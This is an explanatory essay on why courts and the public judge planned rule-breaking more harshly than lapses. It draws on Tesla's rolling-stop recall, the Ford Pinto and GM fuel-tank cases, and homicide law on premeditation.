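# Why a deliberate policy of breaking a rule is judged differently from individual lapses

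## What separates a policy of breaking a rule from a lapse?

Most breaches of a rule are lapses, in which one person, on one occasion, fails to do what the rule requires through inattention, impulse or a choice made on the spot. Others follow from a policy of violation, which is a decision made in advance to break the rule whenever stated conditions hold. Courts, regulators and the public tend to judge the policy more harshly than the lapse, even when each resulting breach looks exactly like a lapse. Lawyers have faced this problem in product-liability suits and prosecutions of companies, and philosophers have faced it in the ethics of risk. It has become more pressing since carmakers began writing driving habits into software, because one programming decision can govern every car that runs it.

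In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published a recall of 53,822 Tesla cars whose software let them roll through stop signs. The cars ran FSD Beta, a test version of "Full Self-Driving". Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system, and a human must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function that let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

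The car came to a full stop unless seven conditions held. The owner had to have switched the function on. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, with sufficient visibility, and already travelling below 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car's software had to detect no "relevant" moving cars near the junction, and no "relevant" pedestrians or cyclists. A rule of this kind is a coded exception, which is a policy of violation written into software so that every copy of the product follows it.

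Tesla first sent the function to test cars on 20 October 2020. A year later it added a menu of driving profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) noted that both Average and Assertive allowed the illegal rolling stop. An owner could therefore get the behaviour without choosing the most aggressive profile. Tesla disclosed this to owners in the descriptions of both profiles, which included the words "may perform rolling stops" (Stumpf, 2022, *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*).

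Journalists noticed the profiles in January 2022. *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022), a Streetsblog article dated 12 January, quoted Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on automated vehicle safety: "Basically, Tesla is programming its cars to break laws." Some Tesla enthusiasts replied that the wording probably referred to driveways and car parks. The article described a recall as unlikely any time soon. Tesla met NHTSA officials on 10 and 19 January, decided on 20 January to disable the function, and did so with a software update over the internet.

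Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", in a post quoted by Claims Journal. He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. The ceiling in Tesla's own report is nearly three times that speed. Tesla also told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function. That evidence in the function's favour is thin, because most of the cars had run the software for a few months at most. LAist's *Tesla recalls autos over software that allows them to roll through stop signs* reports that about 2,000 owners were testing it in the third quarter of 2021 and nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. Koopman worried about the conditions themselves. He said that towns often put all-way stops where children cross without a crossing guard, and that the software sometimes misidentifies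 objects. If it wrongly classed a child as not "relevant", all the conditions for rolling through the stop would be met.

Stop signs are a matter of state law, which NHTSA does not enforce, but it does enforce the federal ban on selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. It said that such defects include "intentional design choices that are unsafe". This is broader than the everyday sense of "defect", which usually means something that has gone wrong. Here the software did what Tesla had built it to do. Under "cause", Tesla wrote that the function "is designed to allow" the car through. Even so, Tesla called it a safety defect in *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners. Further regulatory trouble included a recall of all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, reported a year later by Fortune (2023), and an October 2026 review of a petition about robotaxis speeding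 in school zones, summarised in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

### The driver and the fleet

An ordinary driver who rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction at 5 mph also breaks the law. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, said it knew of no state that permits rolling stops. The driver may get a ticket if a police officer is watching, but usually none is. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said in 2023 that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) attributes that figure to data analysed by Tesla, which has an interest in the answer. But even if the true share were many times higher, rolling stops would still be very common, and federal agencies don't call in individual drivers to discuss them.

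Taken individually, the two events barely differ. The software may even have been more careful than a hurried commuter, at least when its sensors worked, because it checked its conditions at every junction.

A policy differs from a lapse in how the breach comes about. Tesla decided in advance to break the rule, and the people who decided were not the people on the road. The one decision applied at every junction that met the conditions, in tens of thousands of cars. It was written down, as code and as a line in a settings menu, and the company that made it was selling the product. Any of these features could explain the difference in judgement, alone or with others. The recall involved all of them, so it can't be used to tell which ones matter, but other cases involve only some.

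A driver decided years ago that a full stop at an empty junction is pointless, and he has rolled through empty junctions ever since. He has a policy of breaking the rule when nobody is about, but he does his own driving, pays his own fines and commits nobody else to anything. His neighbour rolls through just as often without ever having thought about it. Because the number of breaches is the same, anyone who judges the first driver worse must think that choosing in advance matters in itself, while anyone who finds the two equally at fault cannot think it matters much.

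When a passenger late for a train tells the taxi driver to skip one sign, the person who chooses is not the person who drives, but nobody planned the breach and it happens only once. Separating the two roles might matter because it lets the chooser leave the consequences with someone else. As Stumpf points out, a driver using FSD Beta remained responsible for the car, so the driver, not Tesla's programmers, risked the ticket. But the separation was only partial, because the owner had picked the profile and whoever was driving could have braked.

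Millions of breaches can also occur without anyone ordering them. Streetsblog notes that no car company has ever been prosecuted for fitting an engine that can exceed 100 mph, although no American road allows that speed, or held responsible for customers who set their cruise control above the limit. The makers know that some buyers will speed. Managers of a delivery firm know the same about their drivers when they draw up rounds that nobody can finish within the speed limit, even if they never mention speed. They tolerate a breach that they never ordered. Koopman argues that once a company can predict that people will use its product dangerously, the only open question is how much it should do about it.

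Software that learns from examples is a stranger case. In August 2023 Musk live-streamed a drive in a car running version 12 of Tesla's system, which Tesla trains on video of human driving. He said the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and continued, presumably because it had learned from people who do the same. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. A habit learned this way applies as widely as a policy, since every copy of the program shares it, but nobody wrote it down or, at the outset, decided on it. It does not fit the definition of a coded exception. It is harder to say whether it would begin to fit once the company had noticed the habit and released the software anyway.

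Writing a policy down matters partly because it creates evidence. A memo or a block of code can show what its author knew and when, which is one reason internal documents feature so prominently in accounts of the lawsuits over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a vulnerable fuel tank. A foreman who lets his crew understand, with a shrug, that safety harnesses are optional on short jobs also has a policy, but he leaves no record of it.

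Gain is the hardest feature to establish in Tesla's case. The company charged $12,000 for Full Self-Driving and said the software would accelerate its profitability, but no published figure links any of that money to rolling stops, and the seconds saved went to the people in the car. A policy of breaking a rule also doesn't need a selfish motive. A charity that carries blood to hospitals might tell its volunteers to ignore the speed limit at night. Many individual lapses, however, are selfish, as when a driver runs a red light to catch a flight.

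### Grading fault and answering blame

Criminal lawyers grade fault by the wrongdoer's state of mind. The usual American scheme has four levels and comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, adopted in 1962. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021), reproduced by FindLaw, lists the levels from most to least blameworthy and illustrates the top three with driving examples.

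| Rung | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants the result | A driver steers at a neighbour he hates, meaning to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain, wanted or not | A getaway driver sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A motorist speeds through a crowded area, though the odds of hitting anyone are well under even |
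| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A driver fails to notice that children are leaving a school ahead |

Recklessness and negligence, the two lower levels of fault, also require a gross deviation from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. Judges disagree about how much the levels differ. *Borden* concerned a sentencing law for "violent felonies", and Kagan's opinion, for four justices, held that reckless crimes fall outside it because the offender does not direct force at anyone. Four dissenters replied that a man who drives at 80 mph through a neighbourhood and paralyses a child has made a "deliberate decision to endanger another", quoting an earlier judgment of the Court.

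Lawyers apply the ladder separately to each part of an offence. Tesla acted with purpose in entering the junction without stopping, as does any driver who deliberately rolls through. Neither wants a collision, and the argument about that part is over whether they ignored a serious risk, failed to see it, or ran no serious risk. A company responsible for enough repetitions might count as knowing that somebody, somewhere, will be hurt, though lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

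Under the Code, a purpose still counts when it is conditional, so a robber who means to shoot only if the victim resists still has that purpose. The exception is a condition that "negatives the harm or evil" the law aims to prevent. The provision governs crimes, not traffic tickets, but Tesla's list of conditions (low speed, a clear view and nobody near) reads like an attempt to meet that exception. Musk thought the conditions removed the danger, but Koopman thought they could not as long as the software might be wrong about who was there.

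Most petty offences don't depend on the offender's state of mind. The Code generally requires no proof of it for the lowest grade of offence, and under that approach an officer can ticket a driver for a rolling stop without asking whether the driver was daydreaming or acting on principle. State of mind becomes relevant if the car hits someone. Kagan mentions that courts in Tennessee have convicted people of reckless assault for injuries they caused by running a stop sign.

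Those convictions came ex post, after the outcome was known. NHTSA judged the rolling stop ex ante, on the risk alone, with no injury on record. Writers differ on which event separates ex ante from ex post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* uses the commission of the crime, with some legal powers existing before it and others, such as the power to search a suspect, arising after it. Discussions of risk use the moment when the harm happens or doesn't.

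A person accused of a breach can also admit it but contest the blame. They can justify the act by claiming that it was right in the circumstances, or excuse it by accepting that it was wrong but claiming that they deserve less blame or none. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, starts from the question "Why did you hit him?" Someone who replies that the other man was strangling him offers a justification. Someone who replies that he lost his temper after an afternoon of provocation asks for understanding, without claiming that he was right to hit him.

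The line between justifications and excuses is less clear than the definitions suggest. Both clear the person, wholly or in part, which diplomatic immunity does not, but according to Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, it has proved difficult to agree on how they differ. A father who runs a stop sign because his child is choking in the back seat might say that he was right to hurry, or that he panicked, and both could be true. Musk's reply to the recall is easier to place, and is much closer to a justification than to an excuse. He accepted that the cars kept moving and maintained that this was safe with a clear view and nobody about. He did not say that Tesla had overlooked the law or made a slip.

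## What happened in the Ford Pinto case, and what did it establish?

The Ford Pinto was a small, cheap car that went on sale in the United States in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it onto exposed bolts. Business-ethics textbooks have used the car for decades as an example of a company that put a price on its customers' lives. Ford's managers, like Tesla's, made one decision in advance that applied to every copy of the product. But unlike Tesla at stop signs, Ford did not break a specific rule, because federal regulators had only proposed a limit on fuel leaks in rear-end crashes when its engineers designed the Pinto. Two juries and a court of appeal later had to decide how much worse the managers' decision made Ford's conduct than a mistake.

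### The crash and the fuel tank

On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger. The car stalled in the middle lane. One driver swerved around it, but the next, in a 1962 Ford Galaxie, could only brake, and hit it at somewhere between 28 and 37 mph. The Pinto caught fire at once. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns to his face and body, and lost parts of his left ear and of several fingers.

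He and Gray's family sued Ford and won after a six-month trial. The California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), and its opinion sets out the history of the design. Because Ford argued that the evidence could not support punitive damages, the court had to read that evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs. Its account is therefore the strongest version of the case against Ford.

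According to that account, Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice-president, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds (907 kg) and cost no more than $2,000. Ford was in a hurry and let its stylists decide the car's shape before the engineers had done their usual studies. Because of that shape, the fuel tank had to go behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb an impact, less than in any other American car. European and Japanese makers of small cars preferred to put the tank above the axle. The Pinto also lacked the reinforcing members that Ford used in its overseas cars, and its bumper was little more than a strip of chrome.

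Ford's own crash tests exposed the weakness. When engineers hit prototypes from behind with a moving barrier at 21 mph, the tank was driven forward and punctured. A production Pinto that struck a fixed barrier at the same speed lost its filler neck, and a bolt head pierced the tank. In at least one test, fuel ran into the driver's compartment through split seams. Ford had also tested remedies. A tank with a rubber bladder inside survived at 21 mph, a Pinto with two added side members passed at 20 mph, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 mph.

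The remedies were cheap. A smooth axle housing would have cost $2.10 a car, a shield between the housing and the tank $2.35, and a nylon bladder $5.25 to $8. For $15.30, less than 1 per cent of the price of a $2,000 car, Ford could have fitted a reinforced rear, a smooth axle, a better bumper and eight more inches of crush space. According to the court, that combination would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 mph, about the highest speed at which the Galaxie could have been going.

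Engineers signed off each component to their supervisors, who signed off to theirs, until vice-presidents Robert Alexander and Harold MacDonald and finally Iacocca approved the car for sale. Harley Copp, who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that Ford's top managers knew the tank could rupture at low speed and that the fixes cost little, but went ahead to save money. Ford had pushed Copp into early retirement in 1976. He said this was because he spoke out about safety, while Ford blamed absences and poor work. But the engineer who succeeded him also admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

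The most damaging document was Exhibit 125, a report that MacDonald and others discussed at a product review meeting in April 1971. Exhibit 125 recommended that Ford delay fitting rubber "flak suits" or bladders to the fuel tanks of its cars, at $4 to $8 each, from 1974 until 1976. The court put the saving at $20.9 million in its main text, but the extract from the report in its footnote gives $10.9 million. The judges thought it reasonable to infer that managers had knowingly put profit ahead of a cheap fix. But the delay concerned cars from 1974 onwards, and Ford built Gray's Pinto in October 1971, so Exhibit 125 is better evidence of how Ford's managers thought about fuel tanks than of why Gray's car had the tank it had.

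### Malice without ill will

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. His compensatory damages came to $2,516,000 after a deduction for money he had already received from others. Gray's family received $559,680 and no punitive damages, because California did not let heirs claim them in wrongful death suits. The trial judge then gave Grimshaw a choice between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial on that issue. Grimshaw took the smaller sum and later appealed unsuccessfully to restore more of the award.

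Under an 1872 California statute, a jury could award punitive damages only for "oppression, fraud, or malice". Ford argued that malice meant wanting to hurt the person who was injured. Nobody at Ford had wanted to burn Richard Grimshaw, and the lawmakers of 1872 could hardly have had mass-produced cars in mind.

The court answered that California judges had long found malice without a wish to injure, as long as the defendant acted with "conscious disregard of the probability" of injuring others. Two years earlier, in a drunk-driving case called *Taylor v. Superior Court*, the state's Supreme Court had said that the defendant must be aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately fail to avoid them. The judges found both elements in the evidence against Ford. Its managers had the test results and could have corrected the design at small cost, but decided to put the work off.

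This standard applies equally to a company and to a man who drives home drunk, and it does not require a written policy. It distinguishes a danger that somebody noticed and accepted from one that everybody missed. Among the Model Penal Code's levels of culpability, it is close to recklessness, although Grimshaw's lawyers argued for a higher level by telling the jury that injury was a virtual certainty.

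Ford had a good objection to the jury's instructions. The trial judge had allowed jurors to infer malice from wilful conduct in conscious disregard of its "possible results". Ford pointed out that almost any product could be safer, so almost any design decision disregards some possible injury. The Court of Appeal agreed that the proper word was "probable", but it let the verdict stand because the instructions as a whole, and the way Grimshaw's lawyers had argued the case, made it clear that the jury was considering a serious danger and not a remote one.

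The court also explained why it should punish a design defect when victims can already recover their losses. It reasoned that a manufacturer may find it cheaper to pay victims than to fix the product. The court put Ford's saving at $20.9 million, enough to pay the compensation in this case more than six times over. Ford complained that the punitive award far exceeded the federal maximum fine of $800,000 for a related series of vehicle safety violations. The court replied that the award had to be large because such fines were too small to deter a mass producer.

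Ford could easily afford the reduced award, which was about 0.045 per cent of its net worth and 0.36 per cent of its 1976 income, based on the judges' own figures for Ford's wealth. The judges miscalculated these shares as .005 and .03 per cent.

Ford might do better under later law. The Judicial Council of California's *Punitive Damages* (2007), a model jury instruction, requires "despicable" conduct as well as knowing disregard, and calls for "clear and convincing evidence". Ford had asked for that standard of proof in *Grimshaw*, but the court refused. Federal limits have also tightened. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as "grossly excessive". H2O's *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield* (2026), a casebook note on a Georgia suit over the same kind of Ford tank, explains that judges now weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, how far the award exceeds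 the harm, and how far it exceeds the civil penalties for comparable conduct. The last factor reverses the reasoning in *Grimshaw*, where low penalties were a reason for a high award. Even so, the $3.5 million award was only about 1.4 times Grimshaw's compensation, while the jury's original figure was almost 50 times that compensation.

### The memo that the jury never saw

The court wrote that Ford had engaged in a cost-benefit analysis, "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". Exhibit 125 hardly fits that description, because the long extract in the opinion lists the costs of various fixes and the money Ford would save by waiting, but puts no value on an injury or a death. Most people who tell the Pinto story are thinking of a different document.

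In 1973 two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote a paper called *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*. They estimated what society would gain if vehicles stopped leaking fuel when they rolled over, and compared this with the cost of modifying the vehicles.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
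| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cars and light trucks to modify** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Grush and Saunby put the cost at $137 million, nearly three times the benefit. On their figures, the change would have been worth making only if it cost less than about $4 a vehicle, or if each life was valued at about $690,000 or more.

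In the popular version of the story, Ford used this calculation to decide to let Pinto drivers burn. Mark Dowie made it famous in "Pinto Madness" (*Mother Jones*, 1977), and it has circulated ever since. The essayist Gaynell Gavin repeated it in *Belt Magazine* with the same figures of $200,000 per death and $11 per car.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, refuted this version in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared its paper for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule. The 12.5 million vehicles in it were cars and light trucks from every maker, roughly a year's sales in the United States, not just Pintos. The $11 was the estimated cost of preventing leaks in rollovers, not in rear-end collisions. NHTSA itself had calculated the $200,000 figure in 1972, mostly from the victim's lost future earnings, with $10,000 added for pain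 and suffering.

The dates rule out the popular version. Grush and Saunby wrote their paper about three years after Ford began selling Pintos and more than a year after Gray died, so it can't have guided the design of her car. It can't explain the verdict either, because the trial judge kept it out of evidence and the jurors never saw it.

The paper is still relevant to Ford's reputation, because it shows that people at Ford were willing to multiply deaths by a dollar value and use the result to argue against a safety rule. But they were presenting the calculation to a regulator, in the regulator's own terms, and a government agency that has to choose between safety rules can hardly avoid some calculation like this. Ford also had a long tradition of such analysis. According to the textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall* (2006), Robert McNamara introduced cost-benefit analysis at the company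 before he became Secretary of Defense and took the method to Washington.

The award has also been misreported. In 2010 the Los Angeles Times said that an appeals court had ordered Ford to pay $125 million. The law firm Horvitz & Levy corrected the error in *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010).

### How dangerous was the Pinto?

Mother Jones reported that, by "conservative estimates", Pinto fires had killed 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury, and that the number could be as high as 900. Ford answered in September 1977 with much lower figures drawn from NHTSA's data. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), by the philosopher John Danley, traces the magazine's material to the plaintiffs' side. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford had given information to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, which passed it to Dowie. Copp, Grimshaw's main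 witness, told Schwartz that he had been a major source too.

NHTSA investigated and documented 27 deaths in Pintos that had leaked fuel or caught fire after a rear-end collision. It may have missed some deaths, since the national database of fatal accidents only began in 1975. The database also did not record whether fire or the impact had killed the victim. But the magazine's lower estimate is more than 18 times NHTSA's count, and missing records are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

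Comparison with other cars also partly favours Ford. *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, a WardsAuto column whose author had heard about Schwartz's article from a Ford manager, gives rates that work out at 310 deaths a year per million Pintos on the road, against 313 for the Toyota Corolla and 374 for the Volkswagen Beetle. These figures cover deaths of every kind in 1975 and 1976. Danley reports 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all vehicles.

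A Ford analysis cited by Schwartz found that rear-end crashes with fire, the kind that killed Gray, caused 2.74 deaths a year per million Pintos between 1975 and 1980, about 22 per cent more than the 2.24 for comparable cars. Schwartz warned against relying on these numbers. The comparison group included the Beetle, a rear-engined car with no fuel tank at the back, so the Pinto looks worse than it should. But the figures for the later years include Pintos built with a safer fuel system, which makes the car look better.

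Schwartz also disputed some of the engineering evidence. A prosecution witness in a later trial said the Pinto's bumper was about as bad as those of three rival small cars. Experts had disagreed about whether a bladder was practical, and no carmaker had put a tank within a tank into production. Ford first planned to mount the tank over the axle but dropped the idea, partly because it did not suit the hatchback.

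His account still supports a serious criticism of Ford, though a narrower one than the popular story makes. The Pinto was somewhat more likely than its rivals to burn when another car hit it from behind, and Ford had turned down modest improvements partly because of their cost. The statistics refute the claim that the car was a firetrap. They have less force against the finding of conscious disregard, because a good record in other crashes does not excuse a maker for knowingly leaving in a weakness it could remove for a few dollars. They do affect how serious the danger seems. A jury that believed there had been 500 deaths would have thought injury far more "probable" than one that believed there had been 27.

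### Ford on trial for homicide

In June 1978, under pressure from NHTSA, Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats. Dealers were to fit a longer filler pipe, a new seal on the fuel cap, and a plastic shield between the tank and the bolts. On 10 August, before the repairs had reached most owners, a van hit the back of a 1973 Pinto in northern Indiana. Three teenagers, the sisters Judy and Lyn Ulrich and their cousin Donna, died in the fire. A grand jury in Elkhart charged Ford with reckless homicide, and the company became the first American manufacturer to stand trial for homicide over a defective product.

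Local feeling was so strong that Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac. Ford faced at most $30,000 in fines, less than a hundredth of the punitive damages it owed Grimshaw, but a conviction would have labeled it a criminal and encouraged other prosecutors. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

Ford's acquittal is weaker evidence in its favor than it looks. Indiana had only just made companies liable for reckless homicide, and the law did not apply to the years when Ford designed and sold the car. The prosecutor therefore had to show that Ford had been reckless in the few weeks before the crash by failing to warn owners and repair their cars. Danley notes that Ford's lawyer, James Neal, feared the jurors would judge the design anyway, so he defended the whole car as well as the recall. The prosecution also had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, a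 much heavier burden than in Grimshaw's civil suit. The acquittal is therefore compatible with the finding of malice that the Court of Appeal upheld a year later.

Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Is Pinto Criminal?* (1980) that prosecutors should never have brought the case. One can agree with him and still think that *Grimshaw* was right, since a company may deserve to pay heavily for a decision that doesn't amount to homicide. Neither outcome settled whether Ford's original decision would have counted as criminal recklessness, because no jury had to decide that question.

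### General Motors and the Ivey memo

A lawsuit against General Motors came much closer to the popular version of the Pinto story. On Christmas Eve 1993 a drunk driver ran into the back of a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu in Los Angeles. Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend suffered severe burns. In *Anderson v. General Motors* (1999) their lawyers showed the jury a two-page memo that Edward Ivey, a GM engineer, had written in June 1973.

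Ivey assumed that fuel-fed fires killed at most 500 people a year in GM cars. He valued each life at $200,000, the same official figure that Grush and Saunby used, and divided the total by the 41 million GM cars then on the road. By this calculation, preventing all of these deaths was worth about $2.40 per car per year. Ivey added that a human life was really "beyond value". The Andersons' lawyers argued that GM could have protected the tank for $8.59 a car and had decided that the victims were worth less than that.

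The jurors awarded $4.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages. A judge soon cut the punitive part to around $1 billion, and GM settled with the family while its appeal was pending. Unlike the Grush-Saunby paper, Ivey's memo dealt with the maker's own cars and with fires after collisions of any kind, and the jury saw it. GM disputed the link between the memo and the design, maintaining that Ivey had written it on his own initiative and that no manager had relied on it. If that is true, the memo shows only that one engineer did the calculation, and the Andersons needed other evidence that the company had acted on it.

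### Two faults in one car

A second mechanical fault contributed to the crash that burned Richard Grimshaw. The Pinto stalled because its carburettor float was too heavy and soaked up petrol until it sank, flooding the engine. The Grays had already taken the car back to the dealer several times for stalling and heavy fuel consumption, but the Court of Appeal described no evidence that Ford's managers had known about the float and decided to leave it. The Galaxie hit the Pinto only because the Pinto had stalled, though Gray would probably have lived if the fuel tank had held.

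Both faults therefore contributed to the same injuries in the same car, but only the fuel tank led to a finding of malice. The court's reasons for punishing Ford all concern the tank, whose weakness managers had seen in test results and chosen to accept. The comparison isn't perfect, since a punctured tank threatens death more directly than a stall does. Still, it is about as close as a real case comes to comparing an oversight with a deliberate decision that contributed to the same harm, and the decision was judged more harshly.

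It is less clear what was wrong with the way Ford reached that decision. Two weeks before *Grimshaw* went to the jury, California's Supreme Court had ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* that a manufacturer could defend a design by proving that its benefits outweighed its dangers, which a company can hardly do without comparing the two. Schwartz saw a conflict between the law, which encouraged manufacturers to weigh safety against cost, and juries, which treated that weighing as unconscionable. Psychologists have since tested this reaction in experiments.

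The two rulings can be reconciled if they condemn different things. Under *Barker*, courts ask whether a design is worth its dangers, counting everyone's interests. The judges in *Grimshaw* objected that Ford had let small savings for itself outweigh a grave danger to its customers. On that reading, a company that weighed the danger honestly and found the remedy far too expensive would not have shown malice, while one that skipped a $4 shield would have shown malice with or without a memo. But jurors learn what managers knew mainly from records, and companies can choose which records to create. The best evidence against Ford came from crash tests that a careful manufacturer ought to run.

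## Is a violation worse because the person who planned it had time to think and knew people would be hurt?

Ford's managers had months to think about the Pinto's fuel tank before the car went on sale, and their engineers had crash-test results that showed what could happen to it. Having time to think is different from knowing about a danger, though critics of planned violations often treat them as the same. A planner can deliberate for years without learning that anyone is at risk. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going may have known what he was doing for only a second. If having time makes a violation worse, it is because the planner can't use the excuse of having acted in haste. Knowledge seems to matter because someone who is sure that others will be hurt, and goes ahead, has accepted their injuries as part of getting what he wants.

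### Premeditation in the law of homicide

American homicide law gives planning unusual weight. In 1794 Pennsylvania's legislators divided murder into two degrees and kept the death penalty for the first, which included poisoning, lying in wait and any other killing that was wilful, deliberate and premeditated. They wanted to execute fewer people and used planning to identify the worst murderers. Many other states copied the scheme.

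To premeditate a killing is to think about it beforehand, and to deliberate is to weigh it with a cool head. Judges have never agreed on how much thinking this takes. In *Commonwealth v. Carroll* (1963), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the first-degree murder conviction of a man who had quarrelled with his wife, reached for a pistol on the windowsill and shot her in the head. The court held that the length of time between forming the intention and firing the shot did not matter.

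West Virginia's highest court took the opposite view in *State v. Guthrie* (1995), after a restaurant dishwasher stabbed a colleague who had been flicking him with a towel. The court reasoned that if a moment's thought were enough, every intentional killing would be premeditated, and there would be no difference between first-degree and second-degree murder. It therefore required some evidence that the killer had considered and weighed the decision to kill.

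One reason to judge a planned killing more harshly is that it is better evidence of what the person is like, since an outburst may be out of character and a plan usually isn't. Another is that the planner has had chances to stop. This second reason also applies well to companies. A driver who rolls through a stop sign has a second or two to reconsider, while Tesla's rolling stop ran in test cars for fifteen months before the company decided to disable it. The staff who wrote the descriptions of the driving profiles had at least one obvious occasion to reconsider it.

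James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and historian of the criminal law, denied that planned murders are worse as a class. In *A History of the Criminal Law of England* (1883), he imagined a man who passes a boy sitting on a bridge over a deep river and, out of sheer cruelty, pushes him in. Another man cuts a girl's throat the instant she rejects him. A third, politely asked to pay a debt, pretends to go for the money, loads a rifle and shoots his creditor. Stephen thought none of these men had premeditated in any natural sense of the word, yet he considered them even more savage than murderers who plan. They may also be more dangerous, because a man who will drown a stranger on a whim doesn't need a motive. Psychologists who study quick decisions have found that people sometimes reason similarly.

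Two American cases support Stephen's view. In *People v. Anderson* (1968), a man had killed his partner's ten-year-old daughter, leaving more than sixty wounds. California's Supreme Court found too little evidence that he had planned the killing and reduced his conviction to second-degree murder. In *State v. Forrest* (1987), a man had taken a pistol to the hospital where his father lay terminally ill and shot him while weeping at his bedside. North Carolina's Supreme Court upheld his conviction for first-degree murder and his life sentence. Few people would say that the son was the worse of the two, although he was the one found to have planned the killing.

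The Model Penal Code leaves premeditation out of its definition of murder. Its commentary explains that reflection beforehand may come from a tortured conscience, and that a long inner struggle may show how foreign the act was to the killer's normal character. English law has no degrees of murder. Judges treat significant planning as one factor that can lengthen a murderer's minimum term, and they can weigh it against mitigating factors, including a belief that the killing was an act of mercy. That seems the better approach, because planning counts but does not decide the case by itself.

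Reflection can also make an act safer. Somebody at Tesla had to think about speed limits, sight lines and cyclists to write the seven conditions for a rolling stop, and most drivers who roll through a junction have never made such a list. Someone who spends a month finding out where children cross the road and someone who spends it finding out where the police park have both had time to think, but it would be odd to blame them equally for using it.

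The analogy with murder is also limited because a murderer who premeditates plans the death. Tesla's programmers planned the breach of a traffic rule and, as far as anyone knows, hoped that nobody would be hurt. Their forethought shows that the breach was deliberate, but we would have to know what they believed about the danger to tell whether they accepted that someone would be hurt.

### The driver's emergency and the designer's desk

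Negligence law gives some protection to people who have no time to think. Under the sudden-emergency doctrine, a court judges a driver who faces an unexpected crisis by what a reasonable person could have done in that crisis, even if a calmer person would have made a better choice. The standard is still reasonable care, applied to the circumstances the driver faced.

A New York judge applied the emergency doctrine generously in *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941). An armed robber had jumped into a taxi and ordered the driver to drive. The driver braked hard and leapt out of the moving cab, which rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. This would ordinarily be clearly negligent, but the judge dismissed the family's claim because he did not expect a man with a pistol at his back to weigh the interests of pedestrians.

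Drivers lose this protection if they created the emergency themselves or should have seen it coming. In *Caristo v. Sanzone* (2001), New York's highest court ordered a new trial in a case where a driver had slid down an icy hill into another car. The trial judge should not have told the jury about the emergency doctrine, because the driver knew that it was well below freezing and that snow, rain and hail had been falling for hours, so he should have expected ice. Some courts have gone further and discouraged judges from giving juries any separate instruction on emergencies. Alaska's Supreme Court did so in *Lyons v. Midnight Sun Transportation Services* (1996), reasoning that the ordinary test of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

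In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (The Atlantic, 2013), the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that people may forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a split second, but that programmers of self-driving cars bear more responsibility for a bad outcome because they have time to get the decision right. He called the programmed response "premeditated" and the driver's response reflexive.

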